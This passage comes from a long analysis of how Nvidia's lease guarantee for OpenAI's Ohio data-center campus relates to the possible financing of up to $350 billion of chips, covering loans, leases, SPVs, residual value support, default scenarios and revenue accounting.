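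Other parts of the contract are hard to interpret because Nvidia published the definitions but not the clauses that use them. The contract defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", where RFS means ready for service. This suggests Nvidia might have some liability for a building that SB Energy never finishes, but Nvidia redacted what the payment includes and when it would be due. The contract also defines SB Energy's equity in a building and the rate of return on that equity, so the redacted formula may protect some of SB Energy's own investment as well as its lenders' money.

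Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees after its quarter ended on July 26, so its accounts for that quarter don't show what they might cost. It treats the earlier guarantees as credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else pays a debt) and considers their value insignificant. Nvidia did not say in the 10-Q whether it would treat the Ohio guarantees the same way. An estimate of the Ohio guarantees' value would give investors a better idea of the expected loss than the $105 billion ceiling does.

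## How could chips on this scale be financed?

Nobody has reported what form the chip financing for the Ohio campus would take. In *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment*, Brush, King and Gillespie (2026) wrote only that Nvidia was in discussions "to finance" the purchases. They attributed this to people familiar with the talks, apparently Bloomberg's own sources.

Chips on this scale could be financed in four main ways. Nvidia could lend OpenAI the money or let it pay for the chips later. Nvidia could keep the chips and rent them to OpenAI. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns assets and borrows against them, could buy the chips and lease them to OpenAI. Or outside lenders could fund the purchase while Nvidia guarantees part of the chips' future value. A single deal can combine several of these.

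| Form | Who owns the chips | Who provides the money | When Nvidia gets paid | What Nvidia could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia lends | OpenAI | Nvidia | Over several years | The unpaid debt, less what the chips fetch |
| Nvidia rents out the chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Over several years | Unpaid rent and any unexpected fall in the chips' value |
| SPV buys and leases | The SPV | Outside lenders and shareholders | Around delivery | Whatever it invested in the SPV |
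| Outside loan with Nvidia's guarantee | OpenAI or an SPV | Outside lenders | Around delivery | Up to the guaranteed amount |

### What one gigawatt of chips might cost per year

Dividing $350 billion by the campus's 8 IT-GW gives $43.75 billion of chips per IT-GW, if the figure covers one full set of computers. Suppose OpenAI pays for one IT-GW in five equal installments, at the end of each year, with interest at 8%. Neither company has published a rate or a term for Ohio, so both are assumptions. The standard loan formula is:

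annual payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. OpenAI would pay about $11.0 billion a year, or about $55 billion over five years, of which $11 billion would be interest.

Now suppose someone with good credit guarantees the lender that the chips will still be worth $10.9 billion after five years, a quarter of their price (also an assumed figure). OpenAI's installments would then cover only the interest on that quarter, so they would fall by 17%, to about $9.1 billion a year. After five years, OpenAI would have to give up the chips or pay $10.9 billion to keep them. If it kept them, it would pay slightly more in total than under the first plan, because it would have borrowed the last quarter for longer.

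OpenAI would pay about $88 billion a year for the chips for all 8 gigawatts of IT capacity under the first plan and $73 billion under the second, plus rent for the buildings. Either amount is well above its current annualized revenue of about $50 billion. For the first 800 megawatts, OpenAI would need $35 billion of chips and pay $8.8 billion a year under the first plan.

To compare Nvidia's risk under each form of financing, suppose OpenAI makes two payments on one IT-GW of chips and then fails, and the chips sell for an illustrative $20 billion.

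### Nvidia lends the money or waits for it

Under vendor financing, in which a seller funds its customer's purchase, OpenAI would own the chips from delivery and owe Nvidia the price plus interest. Nvidia would probably want the chips as security, because otherwise it would have to compete with OpenAI's other creditors for any remaining assets if OpenAI went bankrupt.

In the example, OpenAI would still owe $28.2 billion after two payments. Nvidia would recover $20 billion from the chips and lose $8.2 billion.

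Nvidia could bear this loss more easily than a bank because it makes the chips for much less than it sells them for. It reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 26, 2026, which means production costs took up a quarter of revenue. At that margin, chips priced at $43.75 billion would cost Nvidia about $11 billion to make, whereas a bank would have paid out the full price. OpenAI's first two payments would already have brought in $22 billion.

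Nvidia has to pay its suppliers long before a five-year loan is repaid. Its commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, and $92 billion of that falls due by the end of January 2027. It held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities in July. Its total assets were $320 billion, less than the $350 billion that the chips for the Ohio campus could cost.

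If OpenAI added 800 megawatts in 2028 and the other 7.2 gigawatts of IT capacity evenly from 2029 to 2032, and repaid each batch of chips over five years, its debt would peak at about $240 billion. That would still be nearly four times what all Nvidia's customers together owed the company in July.

Nvidia could borrow some of the money itself. In June 2026 it sold $25 billion of bonds with interest rates between 4.25% and 5.625%, depending on how long they run. If it borrowed at 5% and lent to OpenAI at 8%, it would earn the difference, but it would have to repay its bondholders even if OpenAI failed.

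Nvidia already gives some customers extra time to pay, though far less than the Ohio campus would need. Customers generally pay soon after delivery, but Nvidia has given some investment-grade buyers between 90 days and a year. Partly for this reason, the money customers owed Nvidia grew from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in six months. OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, so it would need an exception to get even a year.

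Nvidia could also buy shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI would never have to repay that money. Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion this way, in stages. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, less than a quarter of the $43.75 billion in the Ohio example, so OpenAI would still have needed to raise most of the price elsewhere.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a smaller investment from Nvidia of $30 billion, as part of a larger funding round. At the Ohio price, that would buy about 0.7 IT-GW of chips. As a shareholder, Nvidia would share in any gains but could lose its whole investment if OpenAI failed.

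### Nvidia keeps the chips and rents them out

Under a direct lease, Nvidia would own the chips and OpenAI would pay rent. The arrangement would not need an outside lender, though Nvidia might borrow to cover its costs. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could look for another customer for the chips, although it might first have to recover them through bankruptcy proceedings.

Nvidia, however, would carry the risk of falling chip values even if OpenAI paid every bill. Suppose Nvidia set the rent at $9.1 billion a year, expecting the chips to be worth $10.9 billion after five years. If they turned out to be worth $4 billion, Nvidia would be $6.9 billion short. If OpenAI failed after two payments, Nvidia would still need $32.1 billion to recover the chips' price with interest. If the chips were then worth $20 billion, it would be $12.1 billion short.

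News reports at the time of the September 2025 letter described a similar plan, in which OpenAI would lease Nvidia's chips instead of buying them. The companies did not announce such a lease, so there are no terms to compare.

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia introduced agreements under which AI cloud companies buy its equipment and Nvidia commits to renting computing capacity from them, typically for six years. The cloud companies can sell that capacity to other customers at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. Nvidia may also get a share of what those customers pay. These commitments totaled $36 billion in July.

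A similar promise could support a chip purchase in Ohio. The owner of the chips could borrow knowing that Nvidia would rent any computing capacity that OpenAI stopped paying for. Nvidia would receive the full price for the chips early on, but might later have to pay for capacity it could not use. Nvidia has warned investors that, under its existing agreements, it may lack the demand or the operational ability to use or resell everything it has committed to buy.

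### An SPV buys the chips and leases them to OpenAI

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) would raise some of its money from shareholders and borrow the rest. It would buy the chips from Nvidia and lease them to OpenAI. It would use OpenAI's rent to pay its lenders first, then distribute what remained to its shareholders. Lenders could normally claim only the SPV's assets, mainly the chips and the lease, not those of its shareholders.

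*Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that much of the money for such deals would come from insurance companies and pension funds. These institutions owe annuities and pensions for decades and want investments that pay a steady income over a similar period. But chips may not be useful for that long, so the lenders would want OpenAI to repay most of the debt early in the chips' life.

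Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has used this structure. Valor Compute Infrastructure, an investment vehicle run by Valor Equity Partners, is buying $5.4 billion of computing hardware and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary, according to InforCapital. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for the purchase. The lease is "triple-net", which means the tenant pays the running costs, usually including taxes, insurance and maintenance.

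Nvidia supplies the chips for this project and is one of the main investors in the Valor vehicle. Fintool argues that Nvidia gains a large sale, a share of any profit the vehicle makes, and a customer that can afford to keep buying. Nvidia could also lose its investment if xAI stopped paying and the chips sold for too little. It has not disclosed how much it invested.

The $3.5 billion is about 65% of the hardware's price. If lenders in the Ohio deal provided the same share of $43.75 billion, they would put in $28.4 billion and shareholders $15.3 billion. After two years of repayments on the same schedule as before, the SPV would owe about $18.4 billion. If OpenAI then failed and the chips sold for $20 billion, the lenders would be repaid in full and the shareholders would be left with $1.6 billion, plus whatever the SPV had already paid them. Nvidia would lose money only if it were one of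 those shareholders.

In July, Nvidia's investments of this kind were small compared with the Ohio figures. It had $3.3 billion invested in what it calls "infrastructure financiers", companies that fund data centers and equipment. It put its maximum loss on a group of these investments at $4.7 billion, including money it had promised but not yet paid.

A cloud company can also take the place of the SPV. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone, using its Nvidia chips as collateral. In July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan for equipment to serve OpenAI. Its interest rate was four percentage points above a benchmark, or a little over 8% at the time, close to the rate in the Ohio example. CoreWeave owns the chips and owes the debt, and OpenAI buys computing as a service.

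In the largest precedent, the chip designer Broadcom, an Nvidia competitor, set up a platform with Apollo and Blackstone in 2026 to finance its own AI processors, as described in Converge Digest's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone Launch AI XPV Platform*. It started with $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of computing that Anthropic will use, at sites run by the data center developer Fluidstack. The partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, and Broadcom named OpenAI as another likely beneficiary.

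AI CERTs, a certification company that also publishes AI news, lists three classes of debt for what appears to be the same $35 billion deal. About $6 billion pays slightly more than US government bonds, about $24 billion pays 5.75%, and about $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The last class presumably pays the most because its holders would take losses first.

Most of this financing carries a lower interest rate than the 8% assumed for Ohio. At 5.75%, OpenAI's payment for one IT-GW would be $10.3 billion a year instead of $11.0 billion. The assured end value of 25% would save $1.9 billion a year, nearly three times as much. A guarantee of the chips' future value could therefore help OpenAI more than a modest cut in the rate, though the guarantee would probably lower the rate as well.

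### Outside lenders pay and Nvidia guarantees part of the value

The chips' residual value is what someone would pay for them at the end of the loan or lease. If Nvidia guaranteed part of it, outside lenders could accept lower payments from OpenAI. Nvidia would still receive the full price for the chips early on but might have to pay some of it back years later.

As with the Ohio buildings, Nvidia would guarantee a minimum value for the chips and pay any shortfall. In the example, the minimum would be $10.9 billion for one IT-GW of chips after five years. Unlike the building guarantee, this one could cost Nvidia money even if OpenAI made every payment.

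A guarantee limited to the chips' value at the end might give lenders little protection if OpenAI failed early. After two of the lower payments, the lenders would still be owed $32.1 billion. If the chips sold for $20 billion, the lenders would be $12.1 billion short, but Nvidia might owe nothing because the chips would be worth more than the $10.9 billion it had guaranteed.

Nvidia could instead promise to cover the lenders' first losses, up to a quarter of the chips' original price. It would then pay $10.9 billion in the same case, and the lenders would lose $1.2 billion. Both promises could be called "25% support", but this one would cost Nvidia far more if OpenAI failed early.

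Nvidia has not published either kind of contract for chips, but in August 2026 it announced a plan that includes residual value support.

### Nvidia's August 10 platforms

On August 10, two weeks after the Journal's report about Ohio, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up "independent compute financing platforms". The aim is to raise more than $500 billion over time for customers that buy Nvidia's systems, including leading AI labs.

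Nvidia said in a blog post about the plan that the $500 billion is a total across all the platforms, not a single fund or a commitment to one customer. The money is supposed to come from outside investors. Each firm will decide whether to back a project based on the customer, expected demand, cash flow and the equipment's future value.

The deals would resemble the Valor lease on a larger scale. Brush and colleagues report, citing an unnamed person familiar with the plan, that SPVs could borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time and lease the computing equipment to Nvidia's customers. The SPVs would sell some of the debt privately to selected investors and some as bonds. The equipment would secure the debt, and if one customer dropped out, the SPV could lease it to another.

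*Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (Axios, 2026) compares the plan to securitization, in which investors buy debt that is repaid from the income on a group of assets, such as home loans. Axios notes that lenders would be betting on continued demand for computing, which could weaken if an AI lab found a much more efficient way to build its models or if politicians restricted data centers.

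It is unclear how much of the $500 billion is new money. Executives indicated to Bloomberg that many deals already under way would count toward it. Huang said on television that he had approached only these six firms and that all had agreed to take part. But a memorandum doesn't oblige any of them to fund a particular project.

#### Nvidia's support of up to 25%

Nvidia may provide residual value support "for up to 25% of an opportunity", which it decides project by project. It says this share is much lower than in other arrangements for financing computing equipment, but doesn't name them. The 25% could refer to the purchase price, the debt or the chips' expected residual value, and the amount Nvidia would owe could differ greatly depending on which it is. Nvidia has not said what would trigger a payment.

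If Nvidia's maximum support means a quarter of the price, it could lose up to $10.9 billion on one gigawatt of IT capacity in Ohio and $87.5 billion on $350 billion of chips. It could lose up to $125 billion across the whole $500 billion, but only if it gave every project the maximum support, which it does not plan to do.

Nvidia's support also works like a discount. Nvidia takes on some risk and the customer gets cheaper credit, while the listed price of the chips stays the same. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls it "in a certain sense, a price cut", Roytburg reports. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye made a similar point to Bloomberg, but warned that future demand for the chips would depend more on credit conditions. If nervous lenders raised their rates, some customers could no longer afford to buy.

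#### What lenders would want settled

The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) divides these financings into three kinds, according to what repays the lender:

- Project finance relies on the income from one project, ideally from a customer that has promised to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.
- Structured finance relies on a portfolio of leases and on what the equipment can earn afterward.
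- Corporate credit relies on a company's promise to pay, for example through a guarantee.

A deal for Ohio alone would not spread risk across customers as a portfolio does, because all the rent would come from OpenAI. OpenAI would also find it difficult to use corporate credit without a guarantor. Project finance looks like a closer fit, but a customer's promise to pay for unused capacity is worth little if the customer is insolvent. Repayment would then depend on finding someone else to rent the chips.

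For this reason, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner advises lenders to secure "step-in rights", which let them take over a failed borrower's contracts and keep a project running. Lenders would also need a replacement operator, access to the software, and enough cash to cover a period without rent. The firm argues that the investable asset is the whole working system, including its power supply and customer contracts, not just the chips.

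### Progress since August

No final agreement for any of the six platforms appears to be public as of early December 2026. Nvidia warned in its August 26 quarterly report that the memorandums "may not lead to definitive agreements".

Goldman Sachs has won a mandate to lead the financing and is in talks with investors, according to The Next Web's *Goldman Sachs is courting investors on Nvidia’s $500bn AI-compute financing deal*. The article describes Goldman as effectively the lead lender and, for now, nearly the only one. Banks usually hold such talks before a debt sale to find out whether investors are interested and at what interest rate, but the talks don't commit anyone to lend.

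Bloomberg's source expected the first deals to reach the market within months of the August announcement. They could still arrive roughly on that schedule, though some may be sold privately and attract little attention. A completed deal would not necessarily involve OpenAI.

### Financing Ohio in stages

OpenAI could in principle use the August platforms for Ohio, since Nvidia designed them partly for leading AI labs. But $350 billion would take up 70% of their $500 billion target. Investors would be lending most of the money to one customer at one site, although the platforms are meant to serve a wide range of companies.

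A series of smaller deals would be easier to arrange. The chips for the first 800 megawatts would cost about $35 billion, the same as the first Broadcom deal, which Apollo executives called one of the largest private financings ever. OpenAI would need about ten deals of that size to equip the whole campus. Lenders could see whether OpenAI was paying for the first chips before they financed the next ones, and could raise their rates or refuse to lend if it wasn't.

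Staging would also limit what Nvidia had to promise at the start. A 25% guarantee on the first $35 billion of chips would cap its loss at $8.75 billion, a quarter of what it would risk by lending the full amount itself.

An SPV with outside lenders and limited support from Nvidia therefore looks more likely than a loan of up to $350 billion from Nvidia alone. This would also be consistent with Nvidia's decision in August to reduce its guarantee for the buildings after investors objected. But Nvidia might still lend for an early batch of chips if outside investors asked for too high an interest rate, especially since those chips would cost Nvidia only about a quarter of their price to make.

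## How do the lease guarantee and the chip financing fit together?

The lease guarantee and the chip financing are separate arrangements, and only the guarantee is signed, but they depend on each other. Before OpenAI can earn anything from a building in Ohio, SB Energy has to finish it and connect it to power, and someone has to pay for the chips. In its August 10-Q, Nvidia warned investors that customers might delay purchases because they lack data centers for its products or the money to buy them.

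Nothing in the published text makes the guarantee conditional on chip financing. OpenAI could therefore have a finished building in 2028 and no chips to put in it. It would presumably still owe the rent, with no revenue from the site to pay it. Trouble financing the chips would make a claim on the guarantee more likely.

### The two arrangements compared

| | Lease guarantee | Chip financing |
|---|---|---|
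| Status | Signed in August 2026 | Reported talks, no known agreement |
| What it supports | Land, power and shell for the first 4.25 IT-GW | Up to $350 billion of Nvidia chips |
| Who receives the money | SB Energy, and only after OpenAI defaults | Nvidia, as the seller, unless it lends the money itself |
| Who must repay it | OpenAI, which has promised to reimburse Nvidia | OpenAI, through loan payments or rent on the chips |
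| Life of the asset | 20 years or more | Perhaps four to six years for each set of chips |
| When money is due | Possibly never | Around each delivery, probably from 2028 |

The difference in asset life matters most over time, because the chips would have to be replaced during the lease. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, expects the site to outlast five or more generations of chips, so they would be replaced about every four years. The brokerage INDmoney notes that CoreWeave assumes its equipment lasts six years, which would mean three or four sets over the lease.

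A five-year chip loan made in 2028 would end in 2033, with 15 years left on the first building's lease. OpenAI would then need money for new chips, perhaps from different lenders. Unless the guarantee ends early, Nvidia's risk on the buildings in the 2040s therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI can pay for its third or fourth set of chips.

### The order of events

The guarantee had to come first. According to its standard text, which Nvidia filed with the 10-Q, SB Energy agreed to each lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed it. An affiliate that will buy the electricity and commit to the transmission upgrades set the same condition.

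The leases and Nvidia's promise allow SB Energy to borrow and build. When a building is ready, its lease begins and its guarantee takes effect. OpenAI needs the chips at about the same time but will have to order them earlier.

OpenAI would need the first $35 billion of chips in 2028, then about $79 billion a year from 2029 to 2032 if it added the rest of the campus evenly.

About $186 billion of the $350 billion would finance chips for the nine buildings that Nvidia has guaranteed. The other $164 billion would finance chips for the eight buildings it has only an option to support. If SB Energy couldn't finance those eight, OpenAI would have nowhere in Ohio to put that many chips and no reason to borrow for them.

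### Why the total is not $600 billion

The July report put the guarantee at about $250 billion and the chips at up to $350 billion, but the whole project at only "more than $500 billion". These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

The project cost is what companies spend to build and equip the campus. SB Energy's loans would pay for much of the construction, and the guarantee would reassure the lenders without adding any money. Adding the guarantee to the construction cost would therefore count the same buildings twice.

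A guarantee can also be larger than the construction cost, because it can cover 20 years of OpenAI's payments. If chips account for $350 billion of a $500 billion project, $150 billion is left for everything else. If SB Energy recovered that sum from OpenAI in 20 equal annual payments at 6% interest, OpenAI would pay about $13.1 billion a year, or $262 billion in total. That is close to the reported $250 billion, but the 6% rate is an assumption, and nobody has reported how the companies arrived at their figure.

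Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimated the cost of the buildings another way. Huang has put the cost of a complete AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Burke subtracted the cost of the chips, leaving roughly $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt for land, power and shell. For 8 IT-GW, that comes to between $80 billion and $160 billion, which includes the $150 billion above. As Burke acknowledges, all the inputs come from Nvidia, so the estimate doesn't independently confirm that figure.

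The signed cap of $105 billion works out to about $25 billion per IT-GW, which is more than Burke's cost estimate. That estimate may be too low, or the guaranteed amounts may include interest and other lease costs. The redacted schedule would probably settle the question.

The $350 billion is an upper limit, and it looks like the price of a single set of chips. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems in the first 4.25 IT-GW could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. INDmoney scaled this up to the full campus and got $282 billion to $376 billion. It therefore seems unlikely that the $350 billion covers "the life of the project", as Lilly describes it, unless OpenAI pays far less than Nvidia expects. Replacement chips would not be included in either the $350 billion or the original cost of the project.

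### One default, two contracts

Suppose OpenAI fails two years after opening one IT-GW of capacity in Ohio and still owes $28.2 billion on its chips, as in the earlier loan example. By then, the guaranteed minimum value of the buildings has fallen to $22 billion (an invented figure).

The steps below rest partly on the signed guarantee and partly on a chip loan that nobody has announced:

1. OpenAI stops paying rent. SB Energy notifies Nvidia and pursues OpenAI's parent company and any insurance for lost rent. (Signed terms.)
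2. SB Energy's lenders still expect SB Energy to repay them. They probably have a claim on the buildings and on any money that Nvidia pays. (Assumed, because the loan terms are not public.)
3. Nvidia checks the claim and chooses what to do. SB Energy can't end the lease before Nvidia has had its chance to choose . (Signed terms.)
4. The chip lenders demand their $28.2 billion and try to take the chips. (Assumed.)
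5. Nvidia asks SB Energy to find another tenant, whose rent is worth $14 billion today. Nvidia pays the $8 billion shortfall. (Signed method, invented amounts.)
6. The chips sell for $20 billion, which leaves the chip lenders $8.2 billion short. (Assumed.)
7. Nvidia asks OpenAI to repay the $8 billion. (Signed terms.)

The $20 billion is 46% of what the chips cost. INDmoney cites industry estimates that AI chips lose 20% to 30% of their value each year, which would leave them worth 49% to 64% of their cost after two years. A slightly lower price seems reasonable for a forced sale.

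If Nvidia had made the chip loan, it would also have a claim on OpenAI for the missing $8.2 billion. The clause that ranks Nvidia behind SB Energy applies to claims arising from the guarantee, so it apparently would not cover a separate loan.

OpenAI could also default on the chips alone. If it missed a chip payment but remained solvent and kept paying rent, SB Energy would have no claim on the guarantee. But if the lenders then took the chips, OpenAI would lose the revenue from them and might soon miss the rent too.

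### Why the chips and the building are worth more together

Without chips, the building would be hard to let. A new tenant would have to buy and install new ones before earning anything. At the original price, they would cost about $44 billion per IT-GW, twice the guaranteed minimum in the example. Few companies could do that, and those that could would probably ask for a lower rent. Nvidia would then owe more under its guarantee.

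The chip lenders would have to remove the processors, ship them and find another site with enough power and cooling. Nvidia estimates that one IT-GW holds about 350,000 processors. If demand for computing had fallen, the lenders would have trouble finding a buyer, even though a site might be easy to find.

Both sides would usually do better by leaving the chips where they are and finding one tenant for everything. The exclusivity clause could help if it still applied, because a new tenant would have to use Nvidia's technology and the installed chips would suit it. But the clause would also rule out companies that wanted to use Google's or AMD's processors.

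Outside chip lenders and Nvidia might disagree over the terms. The lenders could threaten to remove the chips unless they got a good price, knowing that an empty building would cost Nvidia more. Nvidia could delay its decision for a year. If the chips lost 25% of their value in that time, $20 billion of chips would be worth $15 billion.

Lenders would want to settle these questions before lending, perhaps by securing step-in rights to the lease. Adding them to the existing lease would need Nvidia's consent, because the guarantee requires it for changes to the lease or the power contracts.

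#### Equipment that Nvidia owns

The signed text already covers equipment that Nvidia or its affiliates own in the buildings. Nvidia may enter to inspect, repossess, remove or sell it, subject to OpenAI's rights under the lease. SB Energy gives up any claim to it, and OpenAI must pay to replace it if it is lost or damaged, unless Nvidia caused the loss. Any lender with a claim on the building must also agree to respect Nvidia's rights under the guarantee.

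These terms would suit a deal in which Nvidia kept the chips and rented them to OpenAI. They could equally apply to a small amount of test equipment, so they are only weak evidence that the companies planned such a deal.

If OpenAI or an SPV owned the chips, the clause would probably not apply, even if Nvidia had lent the money. (Nvidia redacted part of the definition.) Outside lenders would then need their own agreement with SB Energy to get into the building and take the chips.

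### How much Nvidia would lose

Nvidia's loss would depend heavily on who had financed the chips. The table shows Nvidia's payment on the building plus any loss on the chips, before any repayment from OpenAI. The middle column uses the amounts from the default described above, and the last column assumes a weaker market in which the chips and the new lease are each worth half as much. OpenAI's chip payments are the same in every case.

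| Who financed the chips | Chips sell for $20 billion, new lease worth $14 billion | Chips sell for $10 billion, new lease worth $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $16.2 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Outside lenders, with Nvidia covering their first $10.9 billion of losses | $16.2 billion | $25.9 billion |
| Outside lenders without Nvidia's support | $8 billion | $15 billion |

The building payments follow the method in the signed guarantee, but the chip losses are based entirely on assumed deals. The $10.9 billion is a quarter of the chips' original price.

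In the milder case, the whole $8.2 billion shortfall falls within Nvidia's limit, so covering the lenders' first losses would cost Nvidia as much as making the loan itself. The limit would reduce Nvidia's loss only in the weaker market, where the outside lenders would bear $7.3 billion of the shortfall.

The chips and the new lease would probably fall in value together. State of AI argues that the building would be hardest to re-let when the guarantee is triggered, because OpenAI's failure would cast doubt on demand from other AI labs. The same doubts would lower the chips' resale price.

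If Nvidia had made the loan, OpenAI's first two payments would have more than covered the cost of making the chips. Nvidia would have received the full price around the time of delivery if outside lenders had made the loan instead.

If Nvidia lent the money itself, it would have more control after a default. It could offer a new tenant the building and the chips as one package, without bargaining with other chip lenders. In the milder case, the package would have to bring in at least $8.2 billion more than the $34 billion from separate deals for Nvidia to do as well as it would have if outsiders had made the loan.

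## What would the chips be worth to Nvidia's sales?

The reported $350 billion is roughly what Nvidia would charge to fill the Ohio campus with computers once. That is more than Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026. But OpenAI would buy the chips over about five years, and Nvidia is growing so fast that these purchases might make up only about a tenth of its annual sales. Nvidia could count the money as revenue sooner or later depending on how OpenAI paid.

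### The price of a gigawatt of chips

Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of systems in the first 4.25 IT-GW, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per IT-GW. The reported $350 billion for the whole campus works out to $43.75 billion per IT-GW, in the upper half of that range.

Nvidia expects each generation to contain about 1.5 million GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), which implies a price of $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. A bare chip would cost less, because these figures also include ordinary processors, networking and other equipment.

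OpenAI and Nvidia presumably used Nvidia's prices in their talks, so the match doesn't independently confirm the cost.

The final bill could be quite different. The buildings are due to open between 2028 and 2032, so they would probably hold more than one generation of chips, at different prices. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already revised its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028 because its costs are rising. A 10% price increase would raise a $350 billion bill to $385 billion.

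### Comparison with Nvidia's revenue

NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in January. The Ohio chips would cost 1.6 times as much.

Nvidia's revenue has since roughly doubled. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, it was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, which has an extra week, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. That would bring revenue for fiscal 2027 to about $424 billion.

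Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Annual revenue would then be about $740 billion.

On the even schedule used earlier, OpenAI would buy $35 billion of chips for Ohio in 2028 and about $79 billion a year from 2029 to 2032. If Nvidia's revenue stayed at $740 billion, those purchases would be 5% of it in the first year and 11% in each of the next four. That is a large share for one site, but Nvidia's growth wouldn't depend on it.

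The profit Nvidia could earn on the chips helps explain why it was willing to guarantee the buildings. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the current quarter, down from about 75%. At 71.5%, it would earn a gross profit of $107 billion to $143 billion on one generation of chips for the first 4.25 IT-GW. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the $105 billion cap on the guarantee. But this comparison overstates Nvidia's gain from the deal if OpenAI would have bought many of those chips anyway.

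### What exclusivity adds

Nvidia hopes to sell chips for the same buildings several times. If OpenAI replaced the chips every five years, the first 4.25 IT-GW would need four sets over a 20-year lease. At Nvidia's current estimate, the four sets together would bring in $600 billion to $800 billion.

The later sales are worth less today because they are years away. At the midpoint of $175 billion per set, the four sets would total $700 billion. If future sales are discounted at an assumed 8% a year, the four sets would be worth about $430 billion when the first one arrived.

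Exclusivity keeps most rival chips out of the buildings, but the published text doesn't require OpenAI to keep buying from Nvidia. OpenAI could run its old chips longer or put new ones somewhere else. But it would still owe rent in Ohio, giving it a strong reason to keep the buildings full. This could give Nvidia an advantage when the two companies negotiate prices in the 2030s.

The benefit to Nvidia is only the business that competitors would otherwise have won. Suppose OpenAI would have spent a fifth of its chip budget for these buildings on other suppliers. Exclusivity would then be worth about $35 billion in extra sales per generation, rather than the full $175 billion. (The one-fifth is only an illustration.)

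### Nvidia's $600 billion claim

Nvidia says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. This could grow to about 16 gigawatts if Nvidia extends its support to the rest of the Ohio campus. Nvidia values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030.

The $600 billion includes chips for Ohio, so adding the $350 billion to it would count Ohio chips twice. The 12 gigawatts appear to include the first 4.25 IT-GW in Ohio, which would leave nearly 8 gigawatts for other sites.

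At $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost $424 billion to $565 billion and 16 gigawatts $565 billion to $753 billion, so the $600 billion fits 16 gigawatts better. But OpenAI expects to be adding capacity in Ohio through 2032. On the even schedule, only 4.4 IT-GW would be open there by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the optional 3.75 IT-GW would come later. Nvidia has not explained its calculation, but it may expect faster construction or higher prices, or it may be counting orders placed before 2031 for later delivery.

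Very little of the $600 billion was firm revenue when Nvidia's July quarter ended. In its 10-Q, Nvidia reported only $3.2 billion in future revenue from contracts longer than a year, and customers had already paid or been billed for most of that. The figure excludes shorter contracts and predates the Ohio agreement. Still, Nvidia's own word, "opportunity", describes the $600 billion better than "backlog" or "orders".

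The claim also looks large beside Bernstein's estimate that OpenAI's disclosed agreements will cost it $614 billion by 2030, since that sum covers all computing and not just Nvidia's hardware. Timing may explain some of the difference. When OpenAI rents from a cloud company, the cloud company buys the chips at the start and OpenAI pays for them over several years, so Nvidia can book sales by 2030 that OpenAI will still be paying for afterward.

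### When a chip sale counts as revenue

Under US accounting rules, Nvidia records revenue when a customer gains control of the chips, usually around delivery. It can do this before the customer pays, but only if it considers payment probable.

If OpenAI paid $43.75 billion in cash for one IT-GW of chips, Nvidia would record the revenue and receive the cash at the same time. If Nvidia lent OpenAI the same amount for five years at 8%, it could still record $43.75 billion of revenue at delivery but would receive only $11.0 billion in the first year. Nvidia would count the interest separately from chip sales.

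An interest-free loan would reduce Nvidia's chip revenue. If OpenAI paid $8.75 billion a year for five years, the payments would total the same $43.75 billion, but Nvidia would still have to treat part of each payment as interest. At an 8% rate, it would record about $34.9 billion of chip revenue and $8.8 billion of interest.

If OpenAI then failed, Nvidia would normally keep the original sale in its reported revenue. It would record the loss on the loan as an expense, perhaps years later. It would also have to estimate likely losses when it made the loan and record them as an expense then.

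The requirement that payment be probable could matter for a customer with OpenAI's finances. If Nvidia couldn't meet it, it might ship the chips and record no revenue at first, treating OpenAI's early payments as a deposit. OpenAI's cash and access to investors might well satisfy the requirement for a small first batch, but it would be harder to meet for $350 billion of debt.

#### Leases and guarantees

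A lease can count as either a sale or a rental. Companies commonly treat it as a sale if it covers at least 75% of the equipment's useful life, or if the present value of the payments is at least 90% of the equipment's price.

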